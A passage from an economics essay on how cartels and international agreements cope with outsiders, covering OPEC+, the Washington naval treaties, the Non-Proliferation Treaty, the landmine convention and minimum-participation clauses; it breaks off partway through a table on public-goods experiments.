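Rubber still sold for 14 cents in the slump of 1937, more than four times its 1932 price, which suggests that including the Dutch made a real difference. The Spectator's *The World Rubber Agreement* (1934) had predicted this, blaming the failure of earlier restrictions on expansion in Dutch and other areas. But the world economy also recovered between 1932 and 1937, so rubber would have become more expensive without any agreement. The 1937 slump was also milder than the one that ruined the tapping holiday. The prices therefore don't show how much Dutch participation mattered.

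The full membership also included native growers in the Dutch colony and smallholders in Malaya, whose colonial governments had signed for them. The economists Bauer and Knorr condemned the agreement in the 1940s as a device to protect investors in Europe. Later historians agreed that its main aim and main success was to freeze the division of the industry between European estates and Malay smallholders.

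### Oil before 2016

Oil producers outside OPEC also needed years to respond to a higher price. After the price rises of 1973 and 1974, companies invested in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico, and much of the new oil reached the market around the end of the decade. According to The Folio (2026), a website, OPEC's share of world oil production fell from 56 per cent in 1973 to under 30 per cent by 1985.

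Competition from producers outside OPEC accounts for less than half of the fall in the cartel's output between 1979 and 1985. OPEC's output fell by roughly 15 million barrels a day, while output elsewhere rose by about 6 million. Most of the rest reflects lower consumption. Recession reduced demand for oil, and a second large price rise in 1979 and 1980 led users to save fuel or switch to coal, gas and nuclear power.

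Saudi Arabia bore most of the cost of supporting the price, cutting its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to under 3 million at the lowest point in the summer of 1985. Meanwhile, other OPEC members sold more than their quotas or offered secret discounts. Each barrel they sold above quota had the same effect on Saudi sales as a barrel from the North Sea.

In late 1985 Saudi Arabia gave up, raising output and linking its prices to the market, and oil fell from about $27 a barrel to near $10 by mid-1986. Saudi Arabia was responding to outside producers, its OPEC partners' cheating and weak demand all at once, so the collapse does not show the effect of outside producers alone. The episode also illustrates how hard it is to reverse the entry that a high price attracts. High-cost American wells closed, but companies had already paid for their North Sea platforms and went on pumping.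 Frank and Musacchio observed the same problem in rubber, where growers could not recover what they had spent on land and trees, so gluts lasted for years.

### OPEC+ and its new outsiders

The next large outsider was the American shale industry. Its growth helped to bring down the oil price after 2014, and OPEC responded by seeking partners. On 10 December 2016 it signed a Declaration of Cooperation with Russia and ten other producers, and the enlarged group became known as OPEC+. OPEC's members promised to cut output by about 1.2 million barrels a day. The new partners promised to cut about 560,000 more, with over half of their cut coming from Russia. The group then produced about 53 per cent of the world's crude oil, according to The National (2026).

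The price of oil rose from around $50 a barrel at the end of 2016 to more than $80 in October 2018. The cuts probably contributed, but demand was growing, Venezuela's output was collapsing and the United States was restoring sanctions on Iran.

In March 2020 the group briefly lost Russia, its most important newcomer, which refused a deeper cut. Saudi Arabia raised its output, and the price roughly halved within weeks. The pandemic was stopping travel in the same weeks, which weakens the price fall as evidence of Russia's importance. In April the members agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day, their largest cut ever.

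OPEC+ brought in Russia, but the United States stayed outside and has raised its output by more than 8 million barrels a day since 2015, several times the group's original cut. Shale companies were expanding before the group existed, so the cuts did not cause all of this growth. *UAE's exit from OPEC+ reduced the group's share of crude oil production* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), puts the group's share of world crude production at 46 per cent in 2025. Several members made further voluntary cuts from April 2023, but the EIA also reported that the benchmark Brent price averaged $19 a barrel less that year than in 2022. Prices in 2022 had been unusually high after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the drop does not show that the cuts failed.

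The United Arab Emirates left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026. It produced 3.4 million barrels a day in 2025 but could have produced 4.2 million. According to the Middle East Institute's *What does the UAE’s departure mean for OPEC*, it had to leave a larger share of its capacity idle than any other member. An analyst in the Khaleej Times' *UAE’s Opec exit signals a decisive move toward production flexibility* (2026) called it one of the group's "most compliant members".

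The Emirates' exit follows from the stability test in the previous section. Without them, the group's share of world output in 2025 would have been about 42 per cent, so their departure was unlikely to make the price collapse, and they would gain from every extra barrel they sold. The timing also helped, because war with Iran had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz since the end of February, making oil scarce, and the Emirates had a pipeline to a port outside the strait. Qatar, Ecuador and Angola had left OPEC between 2019 and 2024, but each produced far less oil than the Emirates.

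By November 2026 OPEC+ had 21 members. Seven of them (Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Kuwait, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Oman) make the monthly decisions, and recent production agreements have exempted Iran, Venezuela and Libya. The seven had a combined target of 31.01 million barrels a day for November. Nairametrics' *OPEC+ keeps November oil production unchanged at 31.01 million bpd* (2026) reports that some members still have to make up for earlier overproduction, and that Nigeria, which is outside the seven, has been pumping above its quota. Most Gulf members were well below their targets at the start of November, according to The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026). But war had disrupted exports, so their low output is not evidence of discipline.

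A harder problem is how to divide the quotas once Gulf exports recover. OPEC+ commissioned assessments of how much each member can produce, and on 29 November it endorsed them as the reference for the 2027 baselines that help set quotas. But some countries asked for further talks with the consultants, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* reports that ministers put off deciding output levels until June 2027. Iraq was already seeking a higher ceiling, according to the Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026).

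### What usually ends a cartel

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews the empirical research on cartels in many industries and periods. Cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year and others survived for decades. Cheating ended some of them, but the bigger problems were entry by outsiders and the need to adjust the agreement when conditions changed. Disputes over terms affected almost every cartel in the review's sample of case studies and ended about a quarter of the episodes.

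These findings support part of the pessimistic view. Outside competition is among the main dangers to a cartel, and the long-lived cartels in the survey often worked to keep new firms out. But many of the failures began when members could not agree on new shares after demand or capacity changed. Admitting every rival would not have solved that problem and could have made it worse, since there would have been more shares to argue over. OPEC+ faces the same difficulty with Iraq.

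Sorting failures by cause is also somewhat arbitrary, because the causes reinforce each other. When outsiders take sales from a cartel, its members have less to share and more reason to cheat, as OPEC's did in the early 1980s. A fall in demand has the same effect.

Surveys of this kind can also understate the damage outsiders do, because they cover only cartels that formed. They leave out cases where producers never made an agreement because an important rival would not join. The Stevenson scheme was nearly such a case, since its committee at first opposed restriction for that reason.

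## The case that a sufficient group is enough

British rubber growers restricted supply without the Dutch in 1922 and profited from it for a few years. Cases like this suggest that, for some goals, a large enough group gains by holding back even if nobody else does, and can tolerate outsiders who take advantage.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea a precise form in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He considered a prisoner's dilemma with many players, who each either hold back or carry on as before. He called k the smallest number of players who gain by holding back together while the rest carry on.

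The number k is the smallest group size at which each cooperator gets more than it would if nobody cooperated. In Barrett's example from an earlier section, cooperating costs a country 4 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. If nobody cooperates, each country gets 0. A country that cooperates alone gets 3 − 4 = −1. Two that cooperate get 6 − 4 = 2 each, so k is 2. In games of this form, k is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit. With a cost of 49 and a benefit of 1, k is 50.

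In these examples, the smallest groups that gain from cooperating are two countries out of five and 50 out of 150. Barrett found that a treaty could hold together groups of these same sizes. If one country leaves such a group, the others no longer gain from cooperating and give it up, so no member gains by leaving. In a larger group, a member can leave and the others will carry on without it. Pessimists and optimists therefore agree on the size of the group but disagree about its significance. The treaty of 50 benefits its members but secures only a third of what all 150 countries could gain, while the treaty of two secures 40 per cent of what all five could gain.

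A group of size k is thus large enough for its own members to gain, but it may not be large enough to achieve the goal. The group can grow beyond k if something other than the fear of its collapse holds it together. Schelling mentions enforceable contracts, coercion and the golden rule.

He also noticed that a group can be too large. Suppose three of Barrett's five countries commit to cooperating. The other two would then gain by making their own agreement, since each would give up 4 and receive another 6, and all five would end up cooperating. If four countries commit instead, the fifth would lose 1 by cooperating and has no other country to join with. This depends on the first group being truly committed, since otherwise one of the three would gain by leaving.

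Separate agreements are less useful when there are many parties. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, describes a model by Osmani and Tol in which countries can form two environmental treaties instead of one. The second treaty makes a noticeable difference when there are few countries, but when there are many, two small treaties still leave most of them out.

### When one party is enough

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson described an easier case, the "privileged" group. Wikisum's *The logic of collective action*, a set of notes on his book, explains that a member of such a group would gain more from a public good than it would cost to provide it alone. The large player in the unequal version of the restraint game was in this position, and held back 3 units with no agreement. Members of an "intermediate" group notice if one of them stops contributing, but members of a "latent" group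 don't, so they have little reason to contribute.

A powerful country can make an agreement easier to reach, because it may contribute most of what is needed out of self-interest. Smaller parties will often let it do so. This is unfair to the powerful country, but it may still prefer the result to having no agreement.

### How k changes as the group grows

Whether a group of a given size is sufficient can also depend on how many parties there are in all. It doesn't in Schelling's example of a lighthouse that costs 120 and is worth 10 to each shipowner. Twelve owners break even by paying for it and 13 gain, whether there are 20 owners in all or 200, because those who use the light for free don't dim it.

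Whaling is different, because outsiders catch what the members leave. If enough crews hunt without limit, the crews that hold back will be no better off for it, however many they are. The result depends on the number of outsiders, and new ones can keep arriving.

In a third example, a harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels are using it. Of 100 owners, 90 agree to operate a third of the time. On an average day, 30 members' vessels and 10 outsiders' vessels use the harbour, so it stays clear. With 120 owners, all of them would have to join, since a third of 120 is 40. Adding 20 owners therefore raises the number of members needed by 30. With 121 owners, even universal membership would fail unless the members accepted stricter terms.

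### Four ways in which efforts combine

Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other possibilities. The smallest contribution may decide the result, as when a chain breaks at its weakest link, or the largest may. Barrett applied the distinction to international cooperation in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He also discussed goods that are supplied only if countries' total effort reaches a threshold, such as a peacekeeping mission that needs a force of a certain size.

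Suppose five actors each make an effort of 2 when they act alone and can raise it to 10. Four agree to make the full effort, and the fifth stays outside the agreement at 2.

| How efforts combine | No agreement | Four members, one outsider | All five members | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest effort decides | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0% |
| Efforts add up | 10 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
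| The total must reach 40 | Not met | Met | Met | 100% |
| The total must reach 45 | Not met | Not met | Met | 0% |
| The best single effort decides | 2 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The same behavior by an outsider can therefore make the agreement fail or do no harm, depending on the total required. If the total must reach 40, the agreement has only 2 units to spare. If one of the four members went back to an effort of 2, the total would drop to 34 and everyone would lose the benefit, so each member has a strong reason to stay. With a threshold of 30, one member could leave without causing failure, and each might hope to be the one who does.

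When only the best effort among the four members counts, the other three efforts add nothing. Americans paid for the research that produced both polio vaccines, and people all over the world have used them. A good of this kind may still go unsupplied, either because each party would like somebody else to pay or because those who could supply it have little use for it. The International Task Force's chapter cites an estimate that, in 2000, only 10 per cent of research funds went to the 90 per cent of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people.

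Parties are least tempted to free ride when the smallest effort determines everyone's benefit, because a party that does less lowers its own benefit and nobody else can make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this on volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. As they expected, free riding was least common under this weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, where the largest effort determines the benefit. Goals that require everybody may therefore be easier to reach than they look, provided everybody wants them, since a party that doesn't care about the goal can block it by doing too little.

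Whether an agreement needs universal participation can depend on how the parties define their goal. An agreement to reduce an activity can usually succeed without a few countries, but an agreement to end it entirely may need all of them. For example, if the goal is for doctors to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics, each country's efforts add to the total. If the goal is to prevent resistant bacteria from emerging at all, one careless country can spoil the result for everyone, because the bacteria travel.

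### Smallpox and the last country

Smallpox eradication is the clearest case of a goal that needed every country. As long as the disease survived in one country, it could spread back to the others, so none could safely stop vaccinating.

Eradicating a disease does not require every person to be immune. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, uses a standard result from epidemiology: if one infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, the disease dies out once the immune share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R. For polio, R is about 6, so 83 per cent is enough. For measles, R can be more than twice as high, which raises the share above 90 per cent. Once enough people in a country are immune, the rest can safely go unvaccinated, but worldwide eradication depends on the country that does least.

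Barrett's model also shows why the last country might cooperate. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, the last one can end it permanently and never pay for vaccination again. But this may not be enough to persuade it, because it counts only its own savings, although its effort would free every country from vaccination. The disease also becomes less urgent for it as its neighbours succeed, because it is less likely to import an infection. If its own savings are too small, the others will have to pay it or put pressure on it.

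Smallpox eradication saved $1.35 billion a year, including $150 million for the United States and $722 million for India, according to the International Task Force's chapter. International donors contributed $98 million, and the countries where smallpox was endemic spent another $200 million, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. The chapter calculates that the benefits were 459 times the costs, but it counts only the donors' spending as a cost. Adding what the endemic countries spent lowers the ratio to about 150, and Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* gives 90. Any of these ratios would make eradication an exceptionally good investment.

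Smallpox eradication nearly failed. The members of the World Health Organization approved the initial budget by only two votes, and donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash over the first seven years. The main difficulty was that some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease themselves, while rich countries, which had already eliminated it at home, were slow to pay. The smallpox case shows that universal participation is possible when each country has something to gain, but that the last participants may need help more than persuasion.

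### Goals that add up

For many goals, the amount that members achieve depends on how much of the activity they account for, how far they cut it, and how outsiders respond:

net effect = members' share × their cut × (1 − offset rate)

Suppose five actors each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant, and four of them agree to halve their emissions. Those four produce 80 per cent of the total, so if the fifth carries on as before, total emissions fall by 40 per cent.

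If production moves to the outsider and its emissions rise from 100 tonnes to 150, the increase undoes 50 of the 200 tonnes that the members saved. The offset rate is 25 per cent, but the agreement still cuts total emissions substantially, by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 30 per cent.

Now suppose the members' demand for cleaner equipment makes it cheaper, and the outsider buys some too, so its emissions fall to 80 tonnes. The offset rate is then −10 per cent, and total emissions fall by 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.1, or 44 per cent. Barrett thinks agreements to adopt a technology could work this way, since other countries may benefit from adopting the technology once enough have done so.

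Rearranging the formula gives the share of the activity that a sufficient group must account for, which is target ÷ [members' cut × (1 − offset rate)]. To reduce the total by 30 per cent with cuts of 50 per cent, members need a 60 per cent share if outsiders don't respond and an 80 per cent share if the offset rate is 25 per cent. At an offset rate of 40 per cent, they need everyone. Deeper cuts would lower the share needed but give each member more reason to leave.

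The Stevenson rubber scheme is a rough historical example, using the offset rate of 48 per cent from the previous section. On that estimate, the British estates held back 40 per cent of what they could have exported in 1924, and without the scheme they would have supplied about 76 per cent of combined exports. The formula then gives a 16 per cent fall in combined exports. The members still had some effect on supply despite the large offset, though they gave up a considerable share of their own exports to achieve it.

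Every member of the United Nations takes part in the climate negotiations, even those that emit almost nothing. VoxEU's column recommends negotiating with only the 20 or so largest emitters instead. The arithmetic supports this as long as the offset rate stays low, but the formula only adds up past changes, and negotiators have to guess the rate in advance. The rate can also rise over the years as outsiders build factories to supply what members no longer make.

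### Warships and the Washington treaty

A navy's safety depends on how its fleet compares with those of its likely enemies, so members of an arms agreement care which countries stay outside it as well as how much those countries build.

In November 1921, eight countries sent delegates to Washington at the invitation of the United States. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, only the United States, Britain and Japan were then major naval powers. The United States and Britain had the largest fleets, and all three countries were spending heavily on new ships. France and Italy also took part in the naval talks, because Britain feared being the only European country under a limit. The other four (Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal) came to discuss East Asia. The United States did not invite Soviet Russia or Germany, whose fleet the peace treaty had already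 reduced to a remnant.

The five naval powers signed a treaty in February 1922. They agreed to scrap many of their capital ships, meaning battleships and other large warships, and for the most part to build no new ones for ten years. The treaty capped the total tonnage of these ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also limited aircraft carriers.

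The ratio between the American and Japanese fleets was the hardest point to settle. Both navies calculated that Japan would need 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, so Japan asked for 70 per cent and the United States offered 60. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Japan accepted 60 per cent in return for a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands. Its chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, also thought good relations with the United States and sound public finances were worth more than the extra ships.

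Three countries were therefore a sufficient group in 1921, and the absence of Germany and Russia did no damage because neither could build a rival fleet soon. The treaty's main weakness was that it did not limit its members' total cruiser tonnage, and a new race in cruisers followed. Admitting more countries would not have prevented this, because members of an agreement can offset their restraint by doing more of something it doesn't cover.

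### The escalator clause

In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers and other smaller warships, but France and Italy would not accept those limits. The three agreed that any of them could build more if an outsider's construction threatened its security. This became known as an escalator clause, and none of the three used it. The New Zealand Herald's *Japan's Naval Threat* (1938) observed that the next treaty used the same method.

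By then the main outsider was Japan, which had given notice that it would leave the Washington treaty and had walked out of a new conference in London. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without it in March 1936. Italy also declined to sign, largely because of the dispute over its invasion of Ethiopia. Without Japan, whose navy was one of the three largest, the signatories could not agree on how many ships each could have. Instead, they limited the size of individual ships, to 35,000 tons for a battleship, with guns of at most 14 inches.

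NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* contains two provisions for dealing with countries outside it. Article 4 would raise the gun limit to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted 14 inches by 1 April 1937. Article 25 applied if an outside country authorized, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits. A member that wanted to respond had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why. The members would then consult to keep the departure from the limits as small as possible. After three months, each member could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required.

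The clause gave Japan some reason to restrain itself, because Japan would lose the benefit of the others' limits if they invoked it. Britain tried to use this incentive. In 1937 it planned to ask Japan to accept 14-inch guns and to do nothing that would lead others to invoke the clause and, in the words of a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan did not agree, and the gun limit rose to 16 inches.

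In February 1938, Japan refused to reveal its shipbuilding plans to the United States, according to the chronology *Events Leading Up to World War II*. The members suspected Japan of building ships above the limit but could not prove it. On 8 March, the American secretary of state told his London embassy that using Article 25 was open to serious objection and that there was "no completely convincing evidence" (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, 1938).

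Britain, France and the United States invoked the clause anyway. On 30 June they raised the limit for battleships from 35,000 tons to 45,000 and left the gun limit at 16 inches (Hansard, 1938). France had said that it would not build larger ships unless another European power did, according to a press report, *Navy Strength*. Japanese naval circles, according to the same report, thought that a country with a weaker navy had to keep its plans secret.

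The suspicions were correct, as Japan had begun work on the battleship Yamato in November 1937. She displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, so even the new limit was far too low to allow a ship that could match her.

The escalator clause made an agreement possible without Japan, since no member had to fear being stuck with smaller ships. It also kept the response gradual, and members continued to tell each other what they were building. But Japan could loosen the limits without negotiating, and it did so just by refusing to answer a question. A clause of this kind works best when members can see what outsiders are doing. It protects members from outsiders but does little to preserve the limits. War in Europe soon ended the agreement.

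### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, even with important states outside it. It recognized five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. France and China did not join at the start.

France and China stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. But France had said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a member, and in the 1970s it joined other suppliers in restricting exports of nuclear technology. An outsider that follows the rules does little damage. South Africa joined in 1991, after secretly building six nuclear weapons and dismantling them. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

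India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Together with the five nuclear-armed states the treaty recognizes, that makes nine. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty can't account for the whole difference, because many states lacked the means or the desire to build a bomb, and others relied on an ally's weapons. But nearly all the states that could have built nuclear weapons in response to these outsiders have not done so.

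The history of the states that stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that each state mainly needs its rivals to take part, and that this group may be very small. India had fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. Pakistan, which had fought India several times, was determined to match any Indian bomb. Argentina and Brazil stayed out for years partly because of each other. In 1991, before either had joined the treaty, they opened their nuclear sites to mutual inspection, which removed their most important reason for staying out. Sweden and Mexico, by contrast, had no enemies among the states outside the treaty.

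Japan and South Korea are a harder case, since North Korea threatens both. So far they have relied on the United States to deter it. An outside guarantee can therefore make up for a missing member, but only to the extent that the members trust it.

Requiring every state to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before it took effect would have been unworkable. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty needs ratification by only 44 named states, and it is still not in force. Universal membership would not have fully prevented proliferation either, because Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

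### Landmines on Russia's border

Governments willing to ban antipersonnel mines agreed on a convention in 1997 without Russia, China, India, Pakistan or the United States. It took effect in 1999, once 40 states had ratified it, and more than 160 eventually joined. Members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and known casualties from mines and similar devices fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. Casualties have since risen with the wars in Syria, Yemen, Ukraine and Myanmar.

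Some countries outside the treaty banning antipersonnel mines also held back. The United States had stopped exporting these mines in 1992, and the legal trade in them almost ceased. This is an example of a negative offset rate, but an outsider can reverse its policy at any time. In 2024 the United States agreed to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which is a member of the treaty.

For most members, the landmine ban is worth keeping whatever other countries do. Mines that a country lays on its own territory mostly endanger its own farmers and children, often for decades, and few governments expected to need mines against an invasion. Clearing a minefield in Cambodia or Mozambique saves lives there even if Russia keeps its stockpile.

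That changed for Russia's neighbours after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, in which Russian forces laid mines on a vast scale. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five argued that they might need mines to defend their borders. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the text doesn't provide for suspension.

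Russia had been outside the convention from the start, so its absence alone can't explain the departures. Finland and Poland had joined as late as 2012. Their governments had since come to think a Russian attack more likely and mines more useful against one. Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay, which shows that a government's judgement matters too, though Norway's border is much shorter than Finland's.

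The convention's terms may have made the departures more complete than necessary. It bans antipersonnel mines in all circumstances, permits no reservations, and has no equivalent of the escalator clause. A state that wanted to mine one border had to leave altogether. With an escalator clause, it could have remained bound by other obligations, such as the ban on exporting mines. Supporters of the ban would reply that such a clause would give every government an excuse, and that a rule with no exceptions does more to make a weapon disreputable. The choice depends on whether one expects members to face a serious threat from outsiders.

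### Tariffs on computers

Outsiders were much less of a problem for the Information Technology Agreement, under which governments abolished tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telephone equipment and similar goods. Twenty-nine governments announced it at a World Trade Organization meeting in Singapore in December 1996. They accounted for about 83 per cent of world trade in these products, and agreed to go ahead only if participants accounted for about 90 per cent by April 1997. Enough others joined, and the first cuts took effect that July.

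Under the organization's general rules, participants had to offer the lower tariffs to all its members, including those that had promised nothing. An outsider could therefore sell computers duty-free in most of the world while still taxing imports at home. Participants accepted this because the outsiders' markets were small. With 90 per cent coverage, the participants' exporters gained duty-free access to nearly all the markets that mattered to them.

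They would also have gained something with fewer participants. A country that stops taxing imported computers makes them cheaper for its own businesses, whatever other governments do. The reason for the 90 per cent condition was more political. Manufacturers who lose protection at home may resist unless other manufacturers gain access to markets abroad, and the larger those markets are, the easier it is to overcome that resistance.

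More countries joined the agreement later, including China in 2003, and in 2015 a smaller group of governments extended free trade to about 200 more products. India, an early participant, stayed out of the extension because it believed the original agreement had hurt its electronics industry. The new tariff cuts could easily go ahead without India, though they could not have done so without the United States or the European Union.

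### Which outsiders members can live with

The number and size of the countries outside an agreement are poor guides to whether it will survive. Russia was outside the landmine convention for 25 years before any member left because of it, whereas Japan's absence in 1936 was enough to prevent any limit on the number of battleships. It matters more whether an outsider can take away what a member gains from its own restraint. A country that imports cheap computers keeps that gain whatever India does, but Finland gained less from giving up mines once it expected to need them against a Russian attack.

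For arms agreements, this means an outsider can be harmless to most members and intolerable to a few. Counting signatures or adding up the members' share of the world's weapons doesn't show this difference. If Portugal leaves the landmine convention, nobody is likely to feel threatened, but if India gave up its nuclear weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Pakistan would lose its main reason for staying out. Negotiators who can't get every country to join should therefore look for groups of rivals and try to bring in or leave out each group as a whole.

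Members can also tolerate a dangerous outsider if they would have time to respond. The Yamato took four years to build, long enough for other navies to begin larger ships of their own if they learned of her early. This is why the 1936 treaty could leave Japan outside, and why Japan's secrecy damaged it so much. Russia's neighbours would have less time. An invasion might come within days, but making mines and training troops to lay them can take months or years, so these governments left the mine ban treaty before any attack.

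The cases support the view that a sufficient group is enough when each member's contribution adds to the total and outsiders are small and slow to expand, or when members gain more from restraint than they give up. The support is much weaker where one outsider can undo everything or frighten a member into leaving. Like the surveys of cartels, the cases include only agreements that somebody made, so they probably make outsiders look easier to tolerate than they are.

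## Agreements that bind only when enough others have joined

A minimum-participation clause makes it safe to sign early, because the agreement doesn't bind anyone until enough others have joined. It can also discourage refusal, because a party whose signature is needed to reach the minimum would lose the whole agreement by withholding it. Most environmental treaties have such a clause, and AI developers have attached similar conditions to some of their pledges.

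In the five-player restraint game, players joined and left freely, and the group shrank to three. Suppose instead that the agreement binds nobody until all five have joined. A player that refuses can no longer collect 16.5 while the other four hold back, because there is no agreement without it and everybody gets 4.5. If it joins the other four, it gets 12.5. It also loses nothing by joining if somebody else refuses, since the agreement then never takes effect.

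The clause has to cover departures as well as entry. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end just because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force, unless it provides otherwise. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, stayed in force after Canada left in 2012. Under an ordinary entry clause, one of the five players could join, wait for the agreement to take effect, and then withdraw to collect its 16.5. To prevent this, the clause would have to release everyone as soon as one player left.

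### Whether the others would give up

Suppose four players have joined and the fifth refuses. Each of the four gets 4.5 if they keep to the clause requiring all five to join, and 9 if they drop it and go ahead without the fifth. They would all rather go ahead, and nothing prevents them from signing a new agreement to do so. A fifth player who foresees this expects to get 16.5 by refusing, and so refuses.

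One of the remaining four can then refuse for the same reason, which brings the group back to three. If nobody believes an all-or-nothing clause, then it achieves no more than having no clause.

The threat doesn't have to be certain to work, though. The holdout gets 16.5 if the others go ahead without it and 4.5 if they give up, so it will join if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that they will give up, as they agreed to.

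### A short agreement instead of none

Members may also have a milder threat that they would want to carry out. As described earlier, if a country refuses to join, they can sign a short-term agreement, which discourages investment and leaves the holdout worse off. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, derived this from a model in which countries repeatedly pollute and invest in green technology. The result depends on whether a treaty can specify how much each country must invest.

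An invented extension of the five-player game shows why. The players will deal with each other for ten years, and one refuses to join at the start. The other four could sign for ten years and get 9 a year each, or 90 each over the decade. Or they could sign for one year and then ask the holdout again. Suppose low investment leaves each member with only 6 in that year, and the holdout with 10. If the holdout then joins, each of the five gets 12.5 a year for the remaining nine years. The original four get 118.5 each over the decade, so they prefer the short agreement. The holdout gets 122.5, but it would have got 125 by joining at the start.

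If the treaty could prescribe investment, a one-year agreement would work as well as a long one. The holdout would collect 16.5 while the others waited for it, and its total of 129 would make refusing worthwhile again. This is consistent with Battaglini and Harstad's finding that most countries free-ride when a treaty can cover everything. When it cannot cover investment, they found that large coalitions can form and, under some conditions, achieve the full gain from cooperation. They think real environmental treaties are incomplete in this way.

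Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) showed that the threat of a short agreement may sustain large coalitions less often than it seems. They added to the model a second clean technology that countries can build quickly. Countries do not underinvest in this technology when an agreement is about to expire, so if it is cheap enough, a short agreement does little harm to a country that refuses to join, and large coalitions cannot form. The threat works best where the important investments take years to complete.

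### Choosing the threshold

Countries have to set a treaty's participation threshold before they know who will sign. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models this in three stages. Countries first agree on a threshold, then decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. The resulting treaty may include only some of the countries, and the minimum participation clause keeps those countries in it.

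In the 2003 version of the paper, Carraro and colleagues said this explains why all countries often agree to a threshold even when some do not intend to sign. In the five-player game, a clause that raises membership from three to four increases each member's payoff from 6.5 to 9 and an outsider's from 10.5 to 16.5, so a country that plans to stay out has the most to gain from the clause.

A country that doesn't know whether it will end up inside or outside the agreement can compare the average payoff across all five players, which is 8.1 with three members, 10.5 with four and 12.5 with five. Players who think they have an equal chance of any position would therefore choose a threshold of five. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, reasoned this way and added that players would choose a lower threshold if contributions beyond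 some point were useless.

A lower threshold creates a contest over who gets to stay out. With a threshold of four, the first player to refuse gets 16.5, and the agreement then fails unless all the others join. McEvoy's *Not It* (2010) found in experiments that players were more likely to rush to opt out when free riding paid more.

Thresholds in actual agreements are based on the number of parties, their share of the relevant activity, or both. The figures below for the Montreal and Kyoto protocols come from McEvoy and colleagues.

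| Agreement | Number that had to join | Share they had to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine convention | 40 states | – |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 countries | Two thirds of 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting substances |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 countries | 55% of the 1990 emissions it counted, those of industrialized countries |
| Information Technology Agreement | – | About 90% of trade in the products |

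Requiring a minimum number of members protects them from acting almost alone, but it puts little pressure on any particular state, since 40 small countries could have brought the landmine convention into force. Requiring members to account for a minimum share of emissions, as the Kyoto protocol did, makes large parties matter more, but the agreement may still be able to take effect without the largest one. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's threshold, and Russia for about 17 per cent. When the United States withdrew in 2001, the remaining countries still had 64 per cent between them, which was enough to bring the protocol into force. If Russia had also refused, they would have had 47 per cent, which was too little. The protocol took effect in 2005, after Russia ratified it.

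### What people do when someone stays out

Experiments can help show whether people will give up a profitable agreement because one party refuses to join. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, doubted that players who care only about their own payoffs could credibly threaten to do so. They tested this with volunteers in Amsterdam, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four.

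Each player had 20 points a round to keep or put into a common fund. Every point in the fund paid each of the four players 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in another. Players first said whether they were willing to join an organization whose members had to contribute everything. Those who were willing then learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to form it. A single vote against stopped it. An organization cost its members a total of 2 points.

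If every player keeps all 20 points in a round without an organization, each ends with 20. The payoffs below assume that outsiders contribute nothing.

| | Each point pays 0.4 | Each point pays 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
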